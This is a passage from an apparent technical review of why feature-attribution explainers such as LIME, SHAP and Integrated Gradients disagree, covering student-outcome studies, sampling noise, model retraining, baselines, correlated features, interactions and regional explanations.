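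The success in week 5 is weak evidence, because week 4 is both a prerequisite and the week just before. Week 9 separates the two, and there the scores were mostly higher for more recent weeks. This doesn't show that the explainers failed, because a curriculum shows what students need to know and not what a model uses. The model may really have relied on recent behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their features record what students did and not how well they performed, so the model may have had little information about whether a student had mastered the earlier skills.

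### Which explanation teachers trusted

In the follow-up, Swamy and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP on seven online courses and two flipped classrooms, in which students watch lectures before class. They used 110 features and one BiLSTM per course. The two explainers again selected very different features, and sometimes assigned opposite signs to the same feature. In two of the nine courses, KernelSHAP treated the number of different quiz problems a student attempted as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or a sign of success.

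The researchers interviewed 26 university teachers, five of them as a pilot. Each of the remaining 21 saw explanations for two courses and chose the one they trusted most. The options were LIME, SHAP and a deliberately misleading control, which the researchers had made by taking a CEM explanation and switching some signs of passing into signs of failing. The teachers didn't know which was which. These are their choices, converted from the published percentages:

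| Course | LIME | SHAP | Misleading control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, flipped classroom | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| All choices | 13 | 17 | 12 |

The teachers chose the control 12 times out of 42, close to the 14 expected from guessing. Only three of the 21 teachers trusted the same method for both courses. Their preferences depended heavily on the course. Nine of eleven teachers chose LIME for geomatics, but none of the eleven chose it for numerical analysis.

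Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted whichever explanation fitted their existing beliefs, but their own data support this only weakly. Before seeing any explanation, each teacher picked the features they considered most important, and these picks matched the explanation they later trusted in only 26% of cases. The sample was also small and came mostly from the researchers' own networks in science and engineering. Still, the results are a strong reason not to use a teacher's approval to settle a conflict between explainers.

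Eighteen of the 21 teachers came up with at least one idea for improving a course, such as spreading the quiz problems more evenly. The researchers treat this as evidence in favour of the explanations. But an experienced teacher can draw a sensible idea from a wrong explanation, and nobody tested whether the ideas helped students.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy's doctoral thesis (2025), reprints the 2022 comparison with small corrections. Drawing on both studies, it recommends moving away from explainers applied after training and towards neural networks designed to be interpretable. One of its proposals, InterpretCC, uses only a few features or groups of features for each prediction, so the explanation follows from the model's own computation. The disagreement alone does not justify this change, because some of it probably came from LIME's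 default limit and the conversion of altered students into scores. The interviews provide a better reason. If teachers can't tell a sound explanation from a misleading one, there is a strong case for a model that doesn't require them to choose.

### Disagreement and model performance

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024) studied whether explainers agree more when the model performs better. They used nine explainers: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. They used two datasets, one with 12 features for 269 students from an e-learning platform and one with 16 features for 132 students on a Brazilian programming course.

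For each dataset, they trained one small neural network and saved copies at intermediate stages of training. They measured each copy's AUC and the average agreement between its explanations, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two across the copies. Repeating this for feature, rank, sign and signed rank agreement at every value of $k$ gave 64 correlations for the programming course and 48 for the platform. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in 87.5% of cases for the course and 79% for the platform. Most of the exceptions involved feature agreement at high values of $k$, where any two explanations must overlap.

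These correlations are high, but they don't show that better models cause explainers to agree. All the copies came from a single training run, and any two measures that rise steadily during training will correlate. Early in training, the network has learned little, and many features may have similarly small scores, so their order changes easily. Later, a few features may have much larger scores than the rest. Comparing fully trained networks of different quality would be a better test.

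The test sets were also small, with 15% of the students in each, or about 40 people in one and 20 in the other. With 20 students, half of whom passed, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.09. On the platform data, the researchers also left out the 211 students with middling grades, who are the ones an adviser needs help with. This made prediction easier, and the best copy reached a perfect AUC of 1.

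*Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) gives another reason for caution about small education datasets. It compared a linear model's coefficients with a random forest's feature importances over 100 random splits of the data. On OULAD, a large dataset from the Open University, the rank correlation for the top ten features averaged 0.82 and varied little. On two smaller datasets, it averaged about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Although this comparison is between models, it shows how much a ranking from one split can depend on chance.

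Silva and colleagues advise analysts to make sure that a model's AUC is at least 0.8 before relying on explanations. A poor model is a bad basis for advice, but explainers can still disagree when a model meets this threshold. A balanced accuracy of 90.9% implies an AUC of at least 0.82, so all five models in *Evaluating the Explainers* would have met it, and their explainers still conflicted.

### Visagreement and individual predictions

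The idea for that study came from work on Visagreement, a visual tool for finding the cases on which explainers agree most and least. Silva, Guardieiro and colleagues (2025) present the tool in *Visagreement*. It handles tabular data and yes-or-no predictions, and they used it in three case studies with seven datasets in all. Silva, the first author, summarizes the results in *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection*.

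The first case study found no correlation between agreement and two scores of explanation quality. This fits the objection by Neely and colleagues that agreement is not a measure of quality, though the result depends on how well the two scores measure quality. The second study found that models often performed significantly worse on the cases where explainers disagreed most. Disagreement was also disproportionately high for cases in the negative class (labelled 0). The third study looked for features that caused the disagreement and found no consistent pattern.

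The link between disagreement and wrong predictions is potentially the most useful result, because it compares cases under the same model and so avoids the problem of a single training run. But the second case study's two findings may reflect the same effect. If the models made more mistakes on the negative class, and disagreement was higher there for some other reason, disagreement would appear to be linked to errors. Comparing cases within each class would settle this. Predictions near 50% are another possible explanation. They are often wrong, and the features for and against may nearly balance, so small differences between explainers change the ranking. In that case, the predicted probability would already provide most of the warning that a prediction may be wrong.

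### What a student adviser could conclude

Suppose a model predicts that a student will fail, and LIME and SHAP give different main reasons. An adviser could reasonably respond by checking the prediction against the student's recent work and asking the student what is going wrong. The adviser couldn't conclude from the disagreement that either explanation is false. Even if the explainers had agreed, the prediction could still be wrong.

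The scores in the 2022 comparison need particular care because they have no sign. A high score for video watching could mean that it had raised or lowered the predicted chance of passing. The main models also used data from the whole course, so behaviour in the last weeks could rank highly despite coming too late for an early warning. Their explanations don't cover students who were already almost certain to fail after two weeks, because the researchers had removed those students from the data.

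An attribution also can't show that changing a behaviour would change the result, which the teachers interviewed by Swamy and colleagues found hard to accept. Time spent on videos may affect the model's prediction because motivated students watch more of them. If so, making an unmotivated student watch more might achieve little. A university could test this by sending quiz or video reminders to a random half of its at-risk students and comparing how many in each half pass.

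## Separating the explainer's effect from sampling noise and from the model

When two explanations conflict, the cause may be random sampling, a difference between the explainers or a difference between the models. A study can separate these causes only by changing one thing at a time. The hospital comparison by Brankovic and colleagues, for example, changed the model and the explainer together. An analyst can avoid this problem with three checks, best done in this order:

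| What stays the same | What changes | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Case, model, explainer and settings | Random seed | Sampling noise |
| Case and model | Explainer | The explainers' definitions and settings |
| Case, explainer and settings | Model | A difference between the models |

Noise comes first because it lowers every later agreement score. If two runs of explainer A have a correlation of $r_{AA}$ with each other, and two runs of B have a correlation of $r_{BB}$, the correlation we can expect to observe between A and B is roughly

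$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$$

Suppose two runs of LIME correlate at 0.5, while TreeSHAP returns the same scores every time. Even if the two explainers agreed perfectly apart from noise, their observed correlation would be only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5 × 1. This calculation uses the standard correction for attenuation, which assumes independent errors and is only approximate for ranks.

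### Rerunning the same explainer

In an example Hwang and colleagues give from the German Credit dataset, a neural network rejects a loan applicant. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same applicant and network ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Someone who found no overlap between the first run and LIME might attribute it to the difference between the two methods, even though two runs of SHAP can differ just as much.

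On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, the most important feature differed between two explanation runs for the same network in 42.9% of comparisons. Rankings could be unstable even when the model was confident, with predictions above 90% or below 10%.

Drawing a larger sample makes KernelSHAP more stable only if that sample is the source of the instability. KernelSHAP samples sets of features, and it samples background rows to fill in the features left out of each set. With ten features there are 1,024 possible sets, and Hwang and colleagues allowed enough evaluations to cover them all. The instability on Give Me Some Credit must therefore come from the 100 background rows, which they redrew for each run. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the error would take about 400 rows. This would be slow, since one run over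 the 9,000 test cases already took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

Replacing the random rows with 100 typical rows found by clustering gives stable results with less computation. The runs then agree closely with one another, but not with an explanation that uses all the training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data explanation by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random rows. This happens because clustering changes the baseline rows, so the explainer consistently measures each feature's effect against a slightly different baseline.

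The necessary sample size also depends on the model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP ten times per case on up to 100 networks for each of four datasets. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the average Euclidean distance between two KernelSHAP runs was about 83,000 with 25 samples (the default in Captum, the software they used) and 0.45 with 50. This is probably because KernelSHAP's regression has no unique solution when there are fewer samples than features.

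They treated an explainer as stable once the next larger sample size no longer halved the distance between runs. This rule can stop too early, because going from 100 to 125 samples reduces sampling error by only about 11%, so the rule can be met while the error is still large. It would be safer to compare two independent runs using the same measure as for the explainers, and to double the sample size until the runs agree much better than the explainers do.

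Integrated Gradients uses no random numbers, so repeated runs always match, even if it takes too few steps along the path from the baseline. Müller and colleagues therefore tested it by comparing its results at increasing numbers of steps. An explainer whose results have stopped changing may still be wrong, as LIME was in the heart attack study.

### Changing the explainer

With noise under control, Müller and colleagues tested whether the same explainers conflict on every model. They compared five explainers (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP) on each of 20 networks for AG News, 99 for a dataset of dry beans, 100 for breast cancer and 51 for radar signals. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their random starting weights and had nearly the same accuracy. For each network, the researchers ranked the ten possible pairs of explainers from most to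 least similar.

No ordering of explainer pairs by similarity held across all datasets and measures. On the breast cancer data, Gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair by Euclidean distance but typically the least similar by feature agreement. This is probably because both produce small scores, while LIME and KernelSHAP produce larger ones. Euclidean distance then mostly reflects the size of the scores, which feature agreement ignores.

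The ordering also varied between networks trained on the same data. Kendall's tau between two networks' orderings averaged 0.57 to 0.73 for the measures based on top features and 0.69 to 0.95 for Euclidean distance. These averages are probably too high, because they exclude correlations that were not statistically significant. With ten pairs to rank, that removes every tau between about −0.5 and 0.5.

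For sign agreement on the bean data, the remaining values had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.38. Values that were all above 0.5 could not vary that much, so some networks must have ranked the pairs in largely opposite orders. An analyst who finds that two explainers agree on one network should therefore retrain it and check again.

### Retraining the same kind of model

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. If these models rely on different features, a faithful explainer should produce different explanations for them.

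*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* examines which part of training causes explanations to differ. For three tabular and two image datasets, the researchers trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, or only in which neurons were randomly switched off during training. They used four explainers to compare pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy, and only on cases where both networks predicted the same class. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally led to the least overlap in top features, and varying all three sources at once had a similar effect. On the images, the effects of the three sources differed less, but the image networks also had a different design, so the type of data may not be the reason.

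It is important to restrict the comparison to matching predictions. For up to half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy made different predictions. Including those images would mix cases where networks reach the same prediction for different reasons with cases where they reach different predictions.

Hwang and colleagues compared how much retraining and sampling noise changed SHAP's explanations. Retraining generally had the larger effect on their two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, and sampling noise had the larger effect on the two with about 45,000. This could be because a model trained on few people depends heavily on chance. But the relative size of the two effects also depends on the choice of 100 background rows, since using more would reduce the noise without changing the differences between models.

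### Changing the kind of model

The largest of these comparisons is *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (March 2026), which covers 24 datasets. On each dataset, its author trained four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, using three random seeds. He then selected the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class, on average 68.3% of them, and computed Spearman's correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models. This produced 93,510 comparisons.

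The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. On Adult Census, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost, although both made the same predictions for the people compared.

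In 76.8% of comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. This figure overstates the disagreement, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal features in third and fourth place. It also separates the model classes only weakly. The share was 87.6% for pairs of a tree ensemble and the logistic regression, which make up four in ten comparisons, and this implies a share of about 70% for pairs of tree ensembles.

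A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Explanations of two neural networks agree barely more with each other than with explanations of a model from another class. The model class evidently matters, but this result makes "determines" in the paper's title too strong.

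### What counts as the same prediction and a different explanation

The paper defines two models as equivalent if they make the same prediction for every case in a dataset, but its experiment requires them to agree only on the case being compared. XGBoost's average accuracy was 82.7% and the logistic regression's was 79.2%, so on average they must disagree on at least 3.5% of test cases. The results therefore describe individual people who receive the same decision from different models, not what happens when two models always agree.

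Even on the selected cases, the models only have to predict the same class. One model may predict a 51% risk for a defendant and another 99%, and it would be surprising if both predictions had the same explanation.

The cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary. The paper calls rankings with a correlation below 0.5 "more dissimilar than similar", but two rankings with a correlation of 0.5 typically put about two thirds of feature pairs in the same order. The share of comparisons counted as conflicts is 18.0% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 57.7% with one of 0.7. The datasets have between 4 and 856 features, so the correlation sometimes depends on a handful of features and sometimes mostly on hundreds of unimportant ones.

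A more serious problem is that the study doesn't fully hold the explainer fixed. It uses TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these can apply different value functions. It's also unclear from the described set-up whether the SHAP values explain probabilities or log-odds. By default, TreeSHAP software explains log-odds for boosted trees and probabilities for a random forest. This could be one reason the random forest agreed less with the three boosted models (about 0.6) than those models did with one another (above 0.7).

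The paper repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which works the same way for every model, and the gap between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but the gap would also shrink if part of it originally came from using two versions of SHAP. Running KernelSHAP on all five models, with the same background rows and output scale, would settle the question.

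The paper's control for random variation is weaker than it looks. XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed produces the same model. The paper takes the correlation of exactly 1 between models trained on the same data with different seeds as proof that training variance explains nothing, but those models were identical.

### Whether the proof supports the theorem

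The paper also presents a theorem. Let $\rho_{\text{within}}$ be the average correlation between the explanations of two equivalent tree models, and $\rho_{\text{between}}$ the average for a tree model and an equivalent linear model. If the true relationship in the data contains an interaction, so that one feature's effect depends on another's value, the theorem states that

$$\rho_{\text{within}} - \rho_{\text{between}} \ge c > 0$$

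however much data there is. The proof first argues that two tree models with the same predictions must end up with the same SHAP values, because SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data. It then argues that a linear model's SHAP values must stay different because it can't represent the interaction.

The proof does not support the theorem, because the argument for two trees never uses the fact that they are trees. If the argument were valid, it would also apply to a tree and a linear model with the same predictions, and the gap would disappear.

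The argument is also invalid under the marginal rule. Suppose again that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. If one tree splits on $x_1$ and another makes the same split on $x_2$, their predictions match on every real case, no matter how much data we collect. But each tree's SHAP values give all the credit to the feature it uses. Under the conditional rule, the two trees have the same SHAP values, but any linear model with the same outputs has those values too.

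The proof also defines a model as returning 0 or 1, then uses a formula for linear models that return any number. A narrower result may well be true. With enough data, flexible tree models could converge on the true probabilities while a logistic regression could not, even where they all predict the same class. Proving this would require an argument about probabilities, since matching classes are not enough.

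### Whether explanations can tell equally accurate models apart

If models reach the same predictions in different ways, differences between their explanations may be useful. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a good explanation should reveal how such models differ, and that common agreement measures can hide those differences. In their example, one linear model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. The first feature is more dominant in the first model, but measures based on rank and sign treat the two sets as identical.

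Their alternative, AXE, tests whether an explanation's top features are enough to predict the model's output. For each case, it finds the rows in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, then checks whether the model's prediction for the case can be inferred from its predictions for those rows.

AXE, which scores explanations, was tested on ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP, using COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset on crime in American communities. The models decide by race or gender on real data but behave differently on the artificial rows that these explainers create, so a harmless feature appears to matter most. For all ten models, AXE gave the highest score to explanations naming race or gender. Two metrics that measure how the output changes when features change failed in half of their tests.

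This shows that AXE can expose a misleading explanation. But its score depends only on the data, the predictions and the explanation, so a given explanation gets the same score for all models that make identical predictions. In the example with the copied feature, an explanation naming $x_1$ would get the top score for both trees, even though one of them never uses $x_1$.

### Stability of a model and explainer together

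Elangovan and Ting argue that saying a model has stable explanations means little without naming the explainer. In their chest X-ray experiment, they measured how much each network's heat maps from before fine-tuning, the last stage of training, overlapped with those from after it. They used two related explainers, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, on the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means that the highlighted area did not change.

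| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The top two networks swap places when the explainer changes, which supports the argument, but ResNet50V2 comes last with both explainers. Some conclusions about a model can therefore hold for more than one explainer, and testing several explainers shows which ones do. Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 where explanations are critical, because its score barely depends on the explainer. That is a reason to trust the score, but not the explanations. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a faithful heat map may have to change too.

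Another way to test stability is to alter the input slightly. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) rotates, shifts, brightens or compresses images, or adds noise to them, and compares explanations only if the predicted class stays the same. Grad-CAM was the most stable of the four explainers tested on four networks and three datasets.

The filter is sensible, but the published figures for how many images pass it contradict one another. The highest pass rates reported for the five alterations imply that no dataset could average more than 41%, yet the reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%. The ranking of explainers is hard to rely on until someone resolves this contradiction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also point out that an explainer can be perfectly stable while highlighting irrelevant features. For example, an explainer that gave every image the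 same scores would pass any test of stability.

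## Finding out why two explainers disagree

If repeated runs give the same scores and the model stays the same, any remaining conflict comes from what the explainers compute. Krishna and colleagues left the causes of disagreement to later research. Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the value function and the range of perturbed inputs. To find which choice is responsible, an analyst can make the two explainers use the same setting, one setting at a time. If the scores then agree, that setting caused the conflict.

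| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Different output | Explain the same class on the same scale, with one score per feature |
| Different baseline | Give both explainers the same baseline rows |
| Correlated features | Compute Shapley values under both the marginal and the conditional rule |
| Interactions | Compare the effect of adding a feature alone to the baseline with the effect of removing it from the full row |
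| Different neighbourhood | Change the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the noise in SmoothGrad |

### Different outputs

Two explainers can rank features differently because one explains a classifier's probability and the other its log-odds. Suppose a logistic regression gives a defendant log-odds of 2, which is a risk of 88%. His prior crimes add 1.5 to the log-odds and his age subtracts 1.8, so occlusion on the log-odds ranks age first. On the probability scale, removing the prior crimes lowers the risk to 62%, while removing age raises it only to 98%, so prior crimes rank first. The order changes because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens near 100%.

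Categorical features can cause a similar mismatch. If a model has a separate column for each occupation, one explainer may score every column while another gives occupation a single score. In their simulations, Koenen and Wright added up the scores of such columns to get one score per original feature.

### Different baselines

Three explainers can each rank a different feature first, even for a linear model with three features. One example is $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ for a case with the values (1, 5, 2), in a dataset where the features average (0.5, 5, 0).

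| Explainer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $x_1$ |
| Gradient×Input | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | $x_2$ |
| Shapley values, marginal rule | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | $x_3$ |

Gradient and Gradient×Input rank the features in opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −1. All of the scores are exact, so better software or more samples would not bring them closer together.

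The sums of the scores help to identify each method's baseline. Gradient×Input's scores add up to the full prediction of 12 because the method compares the case with a row of zeros, for which the model returns 0. The Shapley values add up to 5.5, the gap between 12 and the average prediction of 6.5. The second feature's value of 5 is far from zero but exactly average, so the feature ranks first under Gradient×Input and last under Shapley values. Integrated Gradients with the average row as its baseline gives (1.5, 0, 4), the same as the Shapley values, so the choice of baseline explains the whole disagreement between Gradient×Input and Shapley values.

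Plain gradients don't use a baseline, but in this model they happen to equal the contributions relative to (0, 4, 1), a case that is one unit lower on every feature.

### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright examined how explainers measure contributions by simulating data for which they knew every feature's true effect. They divided the explainers for neural networks into four groups:

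| Group | Examples | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient, SmoothGrad | None |
| Fixed baseline | Gradient×Input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Zero in the simplest versions |
| Chosen baseline | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | One row that the analyst picks |
| Shapley-based | Deep-SHAP, Grad-SHAP | Many rows from the data |

LRP passes a prediction back through the network layer by layer. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which turns negative values into zero, the simplest version of LRP gives exactly the same scores as Gradient×Input, so agreement between the two is no evidence that either is right.

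In the simulated data, the outcome was a sum of separate effects plus random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\, g(X_i) + \varepsilon$$

For continuous features, $g$ was a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. For categorical features, $g$ gave each category its own effect. The first simulation had 12 features with equal coefficients, and Koenen and Wright ran each setting 200 times. In each run, they trained a network, explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases, and computed Pearson's correlation between each feature's scores and its true effects, $\beta_i g(x_i)$.

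The Shapley-based explainers had consistently high correlations, as did Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the average row as baseline. Gradient×Input came close for straight-line effects and categorical features but did much worse for lines with bends and functions with jumps, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to the whole difference from zero. Gradient and SmoothGrad failed the test for every type of effect, and their correlations for categorical features could be negative. A straight line has the same gradient for every case, so the gradient can't rise and fall with the feature's contribution. Gradients don't measure contributions, so failing this test doesn't mean they measure sensitivity badly.

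How an analyst prepares the data matters because it determines what a value of zero means. Explainers with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable when Koenen and Wright left the features unscaled or divided them by their largest absolute value. Standardising the features or using their averages as the baseline avoided the problem. For categorical features, giving each category its own column generally worked better than numbering the categories, but part of that difference may come from the networks. With 12 categories per feature, the networks accounted for 48% of the variation in the outcome when each category had a column and 37% when the categories were numbered. Even an explainer that faithfully described the weaker network would have matched the true effects less well.

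A second simulation used weak, medium and strong effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The chosen-baseline and Shapley-based explainers tracked strong effects more closely than weak ones. The Shapley-based explainers tended to do best on weak and medium effects.

The gradient methods did far better in a third simulation, where only ten of the 20 features affected the outcome. Koenen and Wright counted how many of them were among the ten features with the largest scores. Gradient found them almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features, since a feature with no effect has a slope near zero everywhere. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did noticeably worse with the average row as baseline. They give even an important feature a score near zero when its value is close to average, so an irrelevant feature can get a larger score.

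Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement between explainers "is mainly caused by different baselines". Their simulations can't show this for real data, because the simulated features were independent and had additive effects, so neither correlations nor interactions between features could cause disagreement. Koenen and Wright acknowledge this restriction and note that they trained only dense networks, the simplest kind.

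The high Pearson correlations are consistent with baselines being the main cause of the disagreement, but they don't prove it, because Pearson's correlation ignores changes of scale as well as the shifts that a new baseline causes. An explainer that doubled every score for age would keep a correlation of 1 with the true effects, yet age could move to the top of the ranking, and changing the baseline would not undo the doubling. A more direct test would give all the explainers the same baseline and measure how much their rank agreement improves.

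The network Koenen and Wright trained on COMPAS would be a good place to try this. They standardised its continuous features, so a baseline of zero already represented the average age and number of prior crimes. If baselines still caused most of the disagreement there, the differences must have come from categorical features such as race and sex, or from using many baseline rows instead of one.

### Correlated features

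Two explainers that use the same baseline data can still disagree if one uses the marginal rule and the other the conditional rule. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference between their scores depends on how much the known features reveal about the unknown ones.

They illustrate this with the model $f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$. The third feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the fourth follows a normal distribution centred on the third, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose only $x_4$ is known, and it equals 1. Under the marginal rule, its contribution is 2, from the term $2x_4$. Under the conditional rule, a high $x_4$ also suggests that $x_3$ is 1, which raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to 0.76 and brings the contribution of $x_4$ to 2.76. The marginal score describes how the model uses $x_4$, and the conditional score adds what $x_4$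 indicates about $x_3$.

Two explainers may disagree because they treat correlated features differently. For a tree ensemble, an analyst can check this by running both the path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP. If the scores change mainly for features that are strongly correlated with others, the treatment of correlation is probably the cause.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explainers on data with known correct explanations and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of explainer did. MAPLE did better than the Shapley-based explainers when correlation was high. Such a ranking depends on how the benchmark defines a correct explanation, because a Shapley value that is exact under the marginal definition is wrong under the conditional one.

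### Interactions

Even with independent features and the same baseline, two explainers can disagree about features that affect the output only in combination. For example, if $f = x_1x_2 + 0.8x_3$, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero, occlusion gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 1 each, because setting either to zero removes the whole product. It gives $x_3$ a score of 0.8. Shapley values split the product equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores become (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and $x_3$ ranks first instead of last.

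Herbinger and colleagues derive a general formula for such conflicts. For a given value function, let $\Delta(S)$ be the part of the output that appears only when all the features in $S$ are known together. In the example, $\Delta(\{1,2\})$ is 1. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \Delta(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} w_S\,\Delta(S)$$

The methods covered by the formula differ only in the weight $w_S$ that they give to interactions:

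| Method | Weight | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The third feature ranks first whenever the weight is below 0.8, and the model doesn't determine the weight. The prediction and the baseline's prediction differ by 1.8. The occlusion scores add up to more than that because they count the product twice, while the scores from adding each feature alone to the baseline add up to less because they omit the product.

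Comparing the first and last rows of the table is a simple way to check for interactions. With $d$ features, the two rows require $2d + 2$ evaluations of the value function, or 16 for COMPAS, compared with 128 for exact Shapley values. If a feature gets the same score in both rows, interactions are unlikely to explain a disagreement about it, although several interactions can cancel each other out.

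Integrated Gradients doesn't fit the formula, because it can divide an interaction unequally. It splits $x_1x_2$ in half, as Shapley values do, but for $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) it gives two thirds to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$, while Shapley values still give each feature half. The two explainers can therefore rank features differently even when they use the same baseline and their attributions add up to the same total.

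The proofs don't show that interactions and correlated features are the only causes of disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as a difference in how methods remove features or treat interactions, which excludes other causes. Their statement that explanations are consistent when there are no interactions or dependencies holds only for explainers that also share a baseline. In the linear example, Gradient×Input and Shapley values conflict without any interaction, and they would do so even if the features were independent.

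An explainer can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the interaction separately. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates a feature's standalone effect from its interaction effect. In the example, a reader would learn that $x_3$ contributes 0.8 by itself and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 1 together.

### Splitting the cases into regions

The GRANITE method is designed to reduce disagreement by dividing the cases into regions within which two chosen explanations are as similar as possible. A small decision tree defines the regions, and the method recomputes both explanations in each region using only that region's rows. In the model $f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, suppose $x_2$ is always −1 or 1, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ are correlated. Splitting on $x_2$ turns the interaction into $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other. Splitting on $x_3$ removes the correlation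 between $x_3$ and $x_4$.

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, by Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, had already used trees to reduce interactions between features. GRANITE extends the idea to correlated features and to groups of features.

Herbinger and colleagues tested it mainly on about 17,000 hourly bike rental records, with ten features such as the hour and the temperature. They trained boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. The table shows how much disagreement remained on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions. Each range covers the three models.

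| Cause and type of explanation | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, local | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Interactions, global | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Correlated features, local | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Correlated features, global | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

A single split removed more than half of the disagreement in every case. In the boosted-tree model, a split helps because a single global curve for the hour mixes two patterns. Predicted rentals peak in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. However, the percentages measure differences in the size of the scores, not their order, so two explanations could still have different top features if those features had nearly equal scores.

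Regions also change what the scores mean. Within a region that contains only working days, "working day" scores zero because it is the same for every case. If GRANITE split the COMPAS data by age, it would compare a 22-year-old with other young defendants, and the explanation would leave out most of the effect of his age. Anyone who reports regional scores should therefore state what the cases in the region have in common.

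Herbinger and colleagues caution that gradually changing effects may need many regions. GRANITE can reduce the number by keeping interactions between two features and removing only those among three or more. On the bike data, it then split only on whether the day was a working day, but the reader has to interpret a joint effect of hour and temperature instead of two separate scores.

### Grouping the features

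Another solution keeps all the cases together but merges interacting features into groups. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) proves that interactions between groups cause explainers to disagree about the groups' scores. It also shows that without these interactions, one explanation would be best by every faithfulness metric.

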